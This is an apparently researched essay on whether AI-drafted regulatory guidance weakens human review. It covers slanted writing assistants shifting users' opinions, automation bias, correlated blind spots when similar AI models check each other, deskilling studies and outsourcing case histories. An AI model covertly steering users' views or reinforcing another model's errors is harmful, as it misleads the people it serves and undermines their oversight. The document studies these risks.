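Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured how far a writing assistant can shift what people think. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. When the others paused, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested continuations that they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

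People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect was smaller but still present among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

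Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which are small effects. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who shared the assistant's view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did just 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

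*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern on more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and felon voting rights, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, an average that includes people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning participants about the bias before or after the task did not help. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told the magazine that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

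These experiments do not closely match the situation of an official reviewing a draft. The researchers slanted the assistants on purpose, surveyed people soon after they finished writing, and recruited members of the public who may have had only weak opinions on the subject. The assistant also influenced people more than the same suggestions did when presented as static text. An official who reads a finished draft is closer to the static-text condition, so the draft may influence them less than these figures suggest. The figures apply better to an official who rewrites the draft with an assistant completing each sentence.

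A draft can also influence a reviewer without being deliberately slanted. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, points out that any assistant has to choose some framings, examples and arguments over others. The reviewer of the New York draft would have started from whatever interpretation of deception it adopted.

### The arithmetic of three wrong choices

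How much these weaknesses matter depends on how many mistakes a draft contains and how many people check it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of catching each of the three wrong choices in the New York draft, and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another. The reviewer will find all three 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the chance of catching each is 40 per cent, that falls to 6 per cent. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation seem to have dealt with each error about 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, a reviewer would find all three less than 3 per cent of the time.

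In practice some mistakes are easier to catch than others, and the hardest one to catch most limits the chance of finding them all. If the reviewer were 99 per cent likely to catch the wrong deadline, 80 per cent likely to catch the narrow definition and 50 per cent likely to notice the missing rule, they would find all three 40 per cent of the time. Getting better at checking deadlines would barely change that figure.

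A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two reviewers miss mistakes independently. When each catches 80 per cent of mistakes, both miss a given mistake only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they find all three mistakes in a draft 88 per cent of the time (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96). But colleagues with the same training may overlook the same things. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, one mistake in ten is invisible to both, and the pair finds all three 70 per cent of the time. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could never raise this above 73 per cent.

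| Who reviews the draft | All three found, if each reviewer catches 80% | All three found, if each reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 51% | 6% |
| Two reviewers with independent misses | 88% | 26% |
| Two reviewers who share half of their misses | 70% | 19% |
| Two reviewers who share all of their misses | 51% | 6% |

A draft can give its reviewers the same blind spot. Two officials from different backgrounds may both forget about stolen weights because the draft they both read does not mention them. A second AI system may be no more independent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that AI agents built on similar models tend to have the same weaknesses, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. An office that asked one model to write the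 guidance and a closely related model to check it might end up near the bottom row of the table.

AI also makes drafts quicker to produce, so there may be many more of them. Suppose the office used to publish ten guidance documents a year and now publishes 50, with three wrong choices in each draft and one reviewer for all of them. If the reviewer still catches 80 per cent of the wrong choices, the number that reach the public rises from six a year to 30. But the reviewer has only a fifth as much time for each document. If that cuts the catch rate to 40 per cent, 90 get through, 15 times as many as before.

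It is unclear how much time pressure would lower the catch rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure can make people rely more on automated advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, the medical experts' rate of automation bias stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, although their estimates in those cases were further from the truth.

Better drafts could offset the extra volume. With reviewers catching 40 per cent of mistakes, the office would be back to six published mistakes a year if the AI made only one wrong choice in every five documents. Models may well become that accurate on deadlines and cross-references. It is harder to say what would count as an accurate definition of deception, because competent lawyers disagree on it. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in draft after draft will also be tempted to read the next one less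 closely.

### Green's case against relying on human review

Many governments treat human review as the safeguard that makes an automated system acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can get around by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Others rely on officials' discretion to override the algorithm. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand how the algorithm works and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice.

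Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust that output more even when it is wrong.

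Green argues that requiring human review can then do harm by legitimising a system that nobody can oversee. The requirement gives legislators and the public a false sense of security about a flawed system, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the relatively powerless employee who was supposed to catch its errors.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use the scores if they may only accompany decisions judges would have reached anyway, and that they can't improve sentences without changing some of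 them.

The New York office could face the same dilemma if a developer challenged its AI-drafted guidance. If staff would have chosen the same definition unaided, the AI saved them writing time. If the draft led them to a different one, an official's approval does not explain why the change was right.

The strongest counter-evidence is that experts seem less prone to automation bias when working in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Green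 does cite experiments with experts, but this pattern suggests conscientious officials may do better than the literature as a whole implies.

Oversight also seems to have worked in some cases. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm they used to screen reports of child neglect and abuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that people show less automation bias when they are socially accountable for their decisions. An official who must defend the definition of deception at a public hearing has more reason to question it than an anonymous reviewer.

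Green's argument also concerns a narrower situation than policy drafting. Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Guidance can take months and pass through several offices, and outsiders may get to comment on it. Some outsiders will have different blind spots from the staff, so an AI safety group, for example, might notice the missing rule on stolen weights. Developers might notice it too, but they have little reason to complain about a gap that spares them from filing reports.

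Green does not want governments to abandon human review either. The article proposes what Green calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision and give evidence that the planned form of human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. But the justification is itself a policy document, which a busy office might ask an AI system to draft, and whoever approved it would have to notice what it left out.

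## Does judgement fade in people who stop drafting?

The third link in the erosion claim is that unused ability fades, first in people and then in the organisation, so a reviewer who can spot a bad definition today may not be able to in five years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same worry about industrial plants where engineers had automated routine control and kept a human operator for emergencies. The operator gets no practice on ordinary days but has to take over when something goes wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The job therefore requires more skill than before and gives the operator fewer chances to maintain it.

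Bainbridge, a psychologist, gave two reasons why the thinking part of the job suffers. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching doesn't replace that practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

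The small state office could end up in the same position as a plant operator if AI wrote all its routine guidance and staff stepped in only when a developer reported something nobody had foreseen. Officials have days to think, though, while an operator may have seconds. *Ironies of Automation* is also a short argument with few measurements, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

If AI does the drafting, an official who wrote definitions for ten years might lose the skill, and a graduate hired last year might never acquire it. Researchers can detect loss only by testing the same people before and after they stop practising, but they can detect a failure to learn by comparing newcomers who work with and without AI.

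### Doctors who got used to AI

Most discussion of lost skill refers to a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing many examinations without it.

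In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the share fell to 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload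 might explain the result. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

The doctors' schedule supports Osmani's doubt, because they still did almost half of their examinations without AI and so never stopped practising. If the AI did cause the drop, it probably made them look less closely, which resembles the complacency of reviewers more than the fading of an unused skill. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed in a way that affected examinations both with and without AI. It could also mean that the AI made up for only part of a real decline.

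A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies they performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but this was no better than their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

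Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. But three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the Norwegian study could have missed a modest change in that group. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran that study, have since described it as meant to generate hypotheses.

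Laboratory experiments cover even shorter periods. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI at first. After the researchers removed the AI, that group solved 76 per cent of the last three problems, against 89 per cent for people who had never had it, and skipped more of them. But people who skip questions minutes after losing an assistant may be less motivated rather than less able. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that found no evidence of harm after the AI was removed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such experiments and cautions that they do not establish lasting skill loss.

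None of this research tests what happens to an official who lets AI write every first draft for five years. The evidence that experienced people lose judgement this way is weak, mainly because nobody has followed them for long enough after they stopped practising.

### Programmers who learned with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to learn Trio by completing two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the underlying concepts, all skills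 people need to supervise code written by AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Programmers with at least seven years' experience also scored lower on average if they had AI. Experienced regulators could be in a similar position when they meet a new kind of AI failure, since long practice with older cases might not teach them much about it.

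Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people in the AI group had used it, and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
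| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The two highest scorers let the AI write the code, as did the people who delegated everything, but then questioned it about what it had written. Office staff might likewise keep learning from AI drafts if they asked why a draft defines deception as it does and what that definition would exclude. But two people are far too few to establish that questioning the AI helps people learn. Participants also chose how to work, so the more curious or able programmers may have chosen the more effective methods. And they took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember months later.

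### Law students and essay writers

Two newer experiments involve work much closer to policy drafting, and their results are more favourable to AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, who synthesised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. One group used AI from the start and the other only for the final revision, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. Both groups analysed the client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it to synthesise the sources did better.

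The researchers think the early help gave these students a stronger analytical foundation. That might mean they understood the law better, or only that they had a better synthesis to work from. In the final revision, AI often improved weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse, so some students who had reasoned well on their own accepted changes they should have rejected.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an analytical essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, and about three-quarters of that advantage remained a week later. They also wrote somewhat better essays in the second session, when nobody could use AI.

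The students with AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching for information, yet they still learned more. This is some evidence against the claim that drafting builds judgement. However, the students who had AI do the work for them lost their advantage in essay quality by the following week, while those who mainly asked it to explain things kept their higher test scores. As in the programming study, students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison between types of use is weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomised groups.

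People seem to learn less when AI does the part of the task that would have taught them, and more when it frees time for that part. The programmers would have learned from fixing errors, but with AI they didn't have to, whereas the essay writers may have learned mostly from reading. An official who also left the awkward incidents to the AI might therefore learn little, even if it saved them a lot of time.

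Research on other learners is also mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and concluded that early training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. But *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on mathematical word problems in supervised tests, while their unsupervised results appeared to improve. An office's published guidance resembles the unsupervised work, and it could keep looking better while the staff who produce it learn less.

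Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on people who apply policy criteria for a living. The recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) do similar work when they judge applicants against a job's requirements. Some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of the job without AI, and two knew they were missing a chance to learn about their candidates' fields by having ChatGPT do the research. Other recruiters used AI to learn new skills. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) raises the possibility, by analogy with other fields, that government case workers could lose skills, but does not measure whether they do.

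### How turnover removes practised staff

An office can lose its experienced drafters through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets how to draft. Suppose everyone in an office has drafted definitions without AI, 15 per cent of the staff leave each year, and no new employee ever drafts without it. After five years, 44 per cent of the original drafters would remain (0.85⁵), and after ten years, 20 per cent.

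Small offices face an additional risk because a few departures can leave them with no experienced drafters. If an office has three experienced drafters and each has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all three will have left is 17 per cent after five years and 52 per cent after ten.

These figures depend heavily on how many new employees have experience of drafting unaided. If one in three gained that experience on the job or arrived with it, 63 per cent of staff in a large office would have it after five years, and the share would never fall below a third. The figures also depend on who leaves, and departures are not random. Newcomers often leave sooner than established staff, which would preserve experience for longer, while a wave of retirements would remove it faster.

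The arithmetic counts people who have drafted. This is only a rough guide to how many can judge, because newcomers might learn to judge in other ways. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a conceptual paper about product development, argues that junior staff who lose their formative tasks may never develop judgement, and that nobody will notice until a genuinely new problem requires it. A small state office might not face such a problem for years.

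### The "policy myopia" model

One paper puts numbers on the decline of a whole institution. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments preoccupied with visible crises will hand more and more decisions to highly capable AI, and will gradually lose the capacity to contest what it recommends. In slightly simplified notation, the central equation is:

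C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

C is the institution's capacity to contest and modify AI recommendations. D is the share of decisions it delegates, from 0 to 1. U is 1 if the remaining capacity goes unused and 0 if people use it. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from full delegation, at 0.08 and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 0.09. An institution that delegated every decision and never used its capacity would therefore lose 17 per cent of it each year and have 39 per cent left after five years. If it delegated half its decisions and kept using its capacity, it would lose 4 per cent a year and have 82 per cent left after five years.

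Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years at the baseline rates, 40 to 50 years at the lowest rates tested, and 8 to 12 years at the highest. Sahoo considers the conclusion robust because institutions reach that point in every scenario. But the equation guarantees a decline. It has no term for hiring, training or relearning, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise, and changing the rates only changes how long the fall takes. Sahoo also says that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation cannot produce a recovery.

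Adding even a simple term for training changes the outcome. Suppose an institution starts with 100 units of capacity, loses 17 per cent of what it has each year and gains 10 units through training. Its capacity then levels off at about 59 units. The 10 units are arbitrary, but the example shows that the outcome depends on how fast institutions replace what they lose, which the model leaves out.

The sources for the two rates are also a problem. Sahoo attributes a loss of 10 to 20 per cent of complex cognitive skill per month to a 2009 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues. Its title, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, indicates that it concerns memory that lasts for seconds and rejects the claim that time alone causes decay. Sahoo takes a figure for the decline of professional expertise from a paper whose title refers to a reaction-time task. For the loss of capability when people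 change roles, Sahoo cites *Feeding the beast*, an article about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Other sources are general works on organisational learning, and books and articles about privatisation and contracting, which at least concern institutions that hand over their work.

The conversion from months to years is also wrong. Sahoo converts monthly losses of 5 to 20 per cent to a yearly loss of 8 to 12 per cent, but even 5 per cent a month compounds to 46 per cent a year.

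Sahoo tests the model against American federal spending and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Budgets can affect expertise, but they don't show whether officials can tell a good definition from a bad one. Judging by their titles and Sahoo's descriptions, none of the sources for the rates of 8 and 9 per cent measured policy judgement. Those rates are assumptions and don't support predictions of how fast a regulator will lose competence.

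### Trading one skill for another

People who stop drafting may get better at more useful work. In a letter with the same title as the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably marks polyps, doctors may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot. They think the shift becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the human skills they need if the AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

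If staff no longer spent weeks on first drafts, they could question developers, study incidents abroad or learn to run technical tests on models. Those skills might protect the public better than the ability to write a definition from scratch. The essay experiment offers some support for this, since students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading, and learned more. But an office could instead use the saved time to cut posts, and the remaining staff would then lose drafting practice without gaining other skills.

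The colonoscopy results do not yet show that the Polish doctors gained more than they lost. If they had redirected their attention to more valuable work, some measure of their performance should have improved. The average number of advanced adenomas they found per examination without AI barely changed, and Budzyń and colleagues did not measure most of the skills that van de Sande and colleagues have in mind.

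To show that moving staff time from drafting to other tasks works, researchers would have to find that staff who stopped drafting got better at the new tasks without getting worse at judging. They could randomly assign some officials to keep writing first drafts and others to spend the same hours testing AI drafts against past incidents. After a year or two, they could compare how well the two groups rule on new incidents without AI.

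Ordinary records of AI use will not settle whether judgement fades. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records show how people use the skills they already have far more readily than whether the next generation is developing any. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with AI and without it separately. A regulator that recorded only the quality of its finished guidance would be tracking only how well its staff perform with AI.

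## What happened to organisations that outsourced design and expertise?

No one has yet observed an office that left its drafting to AI for ten years, but companies and governments have outsourced design work and expert advice for decades, and researchers have followed some of them long enough to see the consequences. These cases bear on the last two steps of the erosion claim, that organisations lose abilities they stop using and then can no longer judge the work they receive.

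### What a buyer needs to know

The management scholars C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel argued in *The Core Competence of the Corporation*, a 1990 Harvard Business Review article, that a company's core competences grow with use and fade without it. They defined a core competence as an organisation's collective learning, especially about how to coordinate different skills and combine technologies. It gives a company access to several markets, contributes a lot to what customers value and is hard for rivals to copy. Honda's skill with engines, for example, served its cars, motorcycles and lawnmowers. A company that buys in a key component may get a better product sooner, but it doesn't build the skills it will need for the next one. A regulator has no rivals, but the small state office might have a core competence in working out which AI failures matter to the public, which it would use in guidance,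 investigations and advice to legislators.

In the same year, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the concept of absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, evaluate and use knowledge from outside. This ability depends on what the organisation already knows. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company's research therefore both produces inventions and helps the company understand other people's. They warned that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see the value of new developments, and so never realise that it should start again. The same could happen to the state office if nobody there understood how developers monitor their models. Its staff would think a draft that left log-tampering out of "deceptive techniques" was complete, and they would miss similar gaps in later drafts.

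If drafting is a core competence, the office should keep doing it. If the office needs only absorptive capacity, it could let others draft as long as its staff know enough to judge the result, which might take much less work than drafting.

### Engine makers that knew more than they made

Some companies have bought designs without losing the ability to judge them. *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) uses interviews and patent records to study aircraft engine control systems, which regulate things like fuel flow. These systems changed from mechanical to digital, and engine makers bought much of the work from specialised suppliers. But the engine makers kept their own experts on control systems, and so knew more than they needed for the parts they made themselves.

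Brusoni and colleagues attribute this apparent waste to how the technologies developed. Some advanced faster than others, and new parts affected the rest of the engine unpredictably. A company that understood only its own parts could not have coordinated its suppliers when that happened. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, a companion paper, therefore argues that deciding whether to make or buy a product is different from deciding whether to make or buy the knowledge behind it.

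AI regulation has both features, because models change quickly and a new ability can make an old definition fail unexpectedly, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. The engine makers' experience suggests that an office could let AI write its drafts and still oversee them, but only if it paid for expertise that its daily work did not seem to require. That may be harder for an office to fund than for rich companies selling expensive engines, since a budget officer may not see why three people should study something that a machine already does.

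### How Fiat lost control of its suppliers

Fiat did not keep enough of that expertise where it needed it. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) draws on 77 interviews, conducted between 1997 and 2008, with managers and engineers at the Italian carmaker, its research centres and 16 of its suppliers. During the 1990s Fiat handed suppliers the design of whole systems, including brakes, suspension, dashboards and airbags. At the peak, suppliers did 85 per cent of the engineering design, measured by vehicle value. Fiat's managers thought the company could specialise in fitting the systems together.

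Electronics made that much harder. Engineers had been able to design a car's fuel intake, engine and exhaust one after another. Once sensors in the exhaust sent information back to the software that controlled the fuel, a change to one part affected all the others. Fiat's project engineers had never designed many of these parts, and gave suppliers vague, incomplete specifications. The suppliers' engineers largely took control of the daily work. The cars usually performed well by the time they went on sale, but redesigning them took so much money and time that several models struggled to break even.

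Fiat still had people with deep knowledge of components in its research centres, but the engineers who dealt with suppliers every day lacked that knowledge. The state office could have the same problem if its one expert on AI monitoring sat in another department while a generalist approved the drafts. An audit of the whole organisation would find the expertise even though it was not improving the guidance.

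Of the cases here, Fiat best fits the claim that outsourcing erodes expertise. The company had designed its cars almost entirely in-house before it outsourced, so it cannot originally have delegated the older mechanical systems because it lacked the ability to design them. *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same two researchers, describes a similar sequence at a European carmaker they call Alpha. According to the publisher's summary, problems with integrating systems emerged as the in-house engineering teams became smaller and less up to date.

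Fiat outsourced electronics partly because suppliers already knew more about it, though, so its engineers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. The new technology might also have caused delays even if Fiat had designed everything itself. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, some with managers who had just reversed the old policy and had reason to blame it.

Fiat recovered. It hired specialists and cut suppliers' share of the design of new systems to about half, but it had, in one manager's words, "no money and no time" to bring everything back. So it began designing all the key systems itself on just a few models, and suppliers could then develop related models from its engineers' solutions. Some projects that used to take 26 months now took 18 or even 15. Fiat also used computer simulation much more in this period, so the new division of labour does not account for all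 the time saved. Still, the case shows that a company can rebuild lost skill, possibly without its staff designing everything.

Watching the field from a distance might not have been enough. A note to *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* cites research on comic-book creators, which found that people need to understand different kinds of knowledge deeply to combine them, not just be exposed to them. For the state office, this suggests that reading a newsletter about AI incidents would be a poor substitute for working through some of them.

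### Banks and new technology

In *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, Weigelt (2009) compared many American banks that had adopted internet banking, which avoids relying on one company's possibly unusual history. Outsourcing gave a bank access to the technology, but the bank still had to connect it to its existing work and use it in the market. Banks that relied more on outside vendors were less able to do this and performed worse.

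Weigelt's explanation is that staff at banks that outsourced had fewer chances to learn by doing. But the causation could also run the other way, since a bank with weak technical staff has more reason to hire a vendor. Market performance is also a poor measure of oversight, because a bank can use its software badly and still notice when a vendor's product is faulty.

### Hospitals that hired consultants

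Governments buy advice as well as technology, and critics have long complained that they become dependent on it. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The management consultancy effect*, tested this claim using accounts from 2009/10 to 2012/13 for between 120 and 128 of the trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. The trusts spent an average of about £1.2 million each per year on management consultants.

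Trusts that spent more on consultants in one year also spent more in the next, even when Sturdy and colleagues adjusted for size, activity, location and other differences. A trust that spent £100,000 more than an otherwise similar trust in one year typically spent £52,000 to £59,000 more the year after. Sturdy and colleagues call this "demand inflation" and suggest that consultants help anxious managers feel in control, but only until the consultants leave and new doubts arise. Consultants also have a commercial interest in finding further problems to solve.

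If the difference in spending shrinks by the same proportion each year, only £14,000 to £21,000 of the original £100,000 is left after three years, which fits a habit better than a growing addiction. A lasting need could also produce this pattern, since a trust with a troubled building project may require advice for several years. Higher spending on consultants also went with higher running costs, and the result was similar when Sturdy and colleagues used the previous year's spending. That makes it less likely that inefficiency in a given year simply led trusts to hire consultants that year, but a long-standing problem could still explain both.

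*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that NHS trusts that used consultants heavily had fewer managers of their own, as might be expected if consultants caused hospitals to lose competence. The study covered an average of 125 trusts a year over six years. If anything, trusts with more managers relative to their total staff spent more on consultants, although this result was statistically weak. The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*, which summarises the research, adds that greater use of consultants had no significant effect on how patients rated the quality of hospital services.

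However, the number of managers does not measure what they know. A trust could keep every manager and still have none who could write a plan without help. A more informative finding is that trusts spent less on consultants when more of their managers did similar work to the consultants, such as planning and designing how others worked. These managers may have made outside help unnecessary, or they may have resisted consultants as rivals. Either way, an office that wants to avoid depending on AI drafts may need people who regularly do that kind of work, not just more people.

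### Legislatures that copied bills

US state legislators can get whole bills from outside groups, which is closer to what the office would get from an AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative legislators and businesses, writes model bills for its members to introduce. Other groups across the political spectrum do the same. In 2019 reporters from USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from such models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of them had become law. Some legislators seem to have hardly read what they copied. In 2011 a Florida legislator introduced a resolution on corporate tax that still contained ALEC's mission statement.

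In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the wording of state bills with ALEC's models. Legislators relied on the models more when they had less time and fewer staff to develop policy, and when they already leaned towards conservative or business-friendly positions. ALEC in effect supplied expertise that their own legislatures lacked. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray measured how much wording states took from one another as policies spread. Legislatures with short sessions, low pay and few staff copied more.

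Here weakness seems to be mainly the cause of delegation, not the result. A legislature's pay, staffing and calendar change slowly, and state constitutions fix some of them, so copying a few bills is unlikely to have made a legislature part-time. Neither article tested whether legislators who copied bills became worse at judging them. The articles do show who is likely to rely most on AI drafts, which are easier to get than model bills and can cover any subject. Those institutions may well be the least able to check the drafts.

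The US Congress also lost some of its drafting expertise before language models existed. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how the House of Representatives used to write tax law. Members first agreed on an outline of the policy. A specialist drafter, Ward Hussey, then questioned their staff about its consequences and alternatives before he wrote the statute. In the mid-1990s the tax-writing committee began requiring a finished text before it debated a bill, and its staff shrank sharply after 1994.

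The questioning seems to have mattered more than who wrote the law. Members of Congress did not draft tax law in Hussey's day either, but an expert made their staff defend each choice before any text was written. Much of that process had disappeared by the time offices began to submit AI-written bills. Anyone comparing the quality of tax law before and after AI would need to avoid blaming AI for a decline that began earlier.

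### The aviation regulator and Boeing

The closest parallel to an office that uses AI to help govern AI comes from aviation, where a regulator relied on a manufacturer to check its own aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new designs are safe, but for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the work. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to its managers. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, a few dozen of its staff oversaw a Boeing unit of around 1,500 people.

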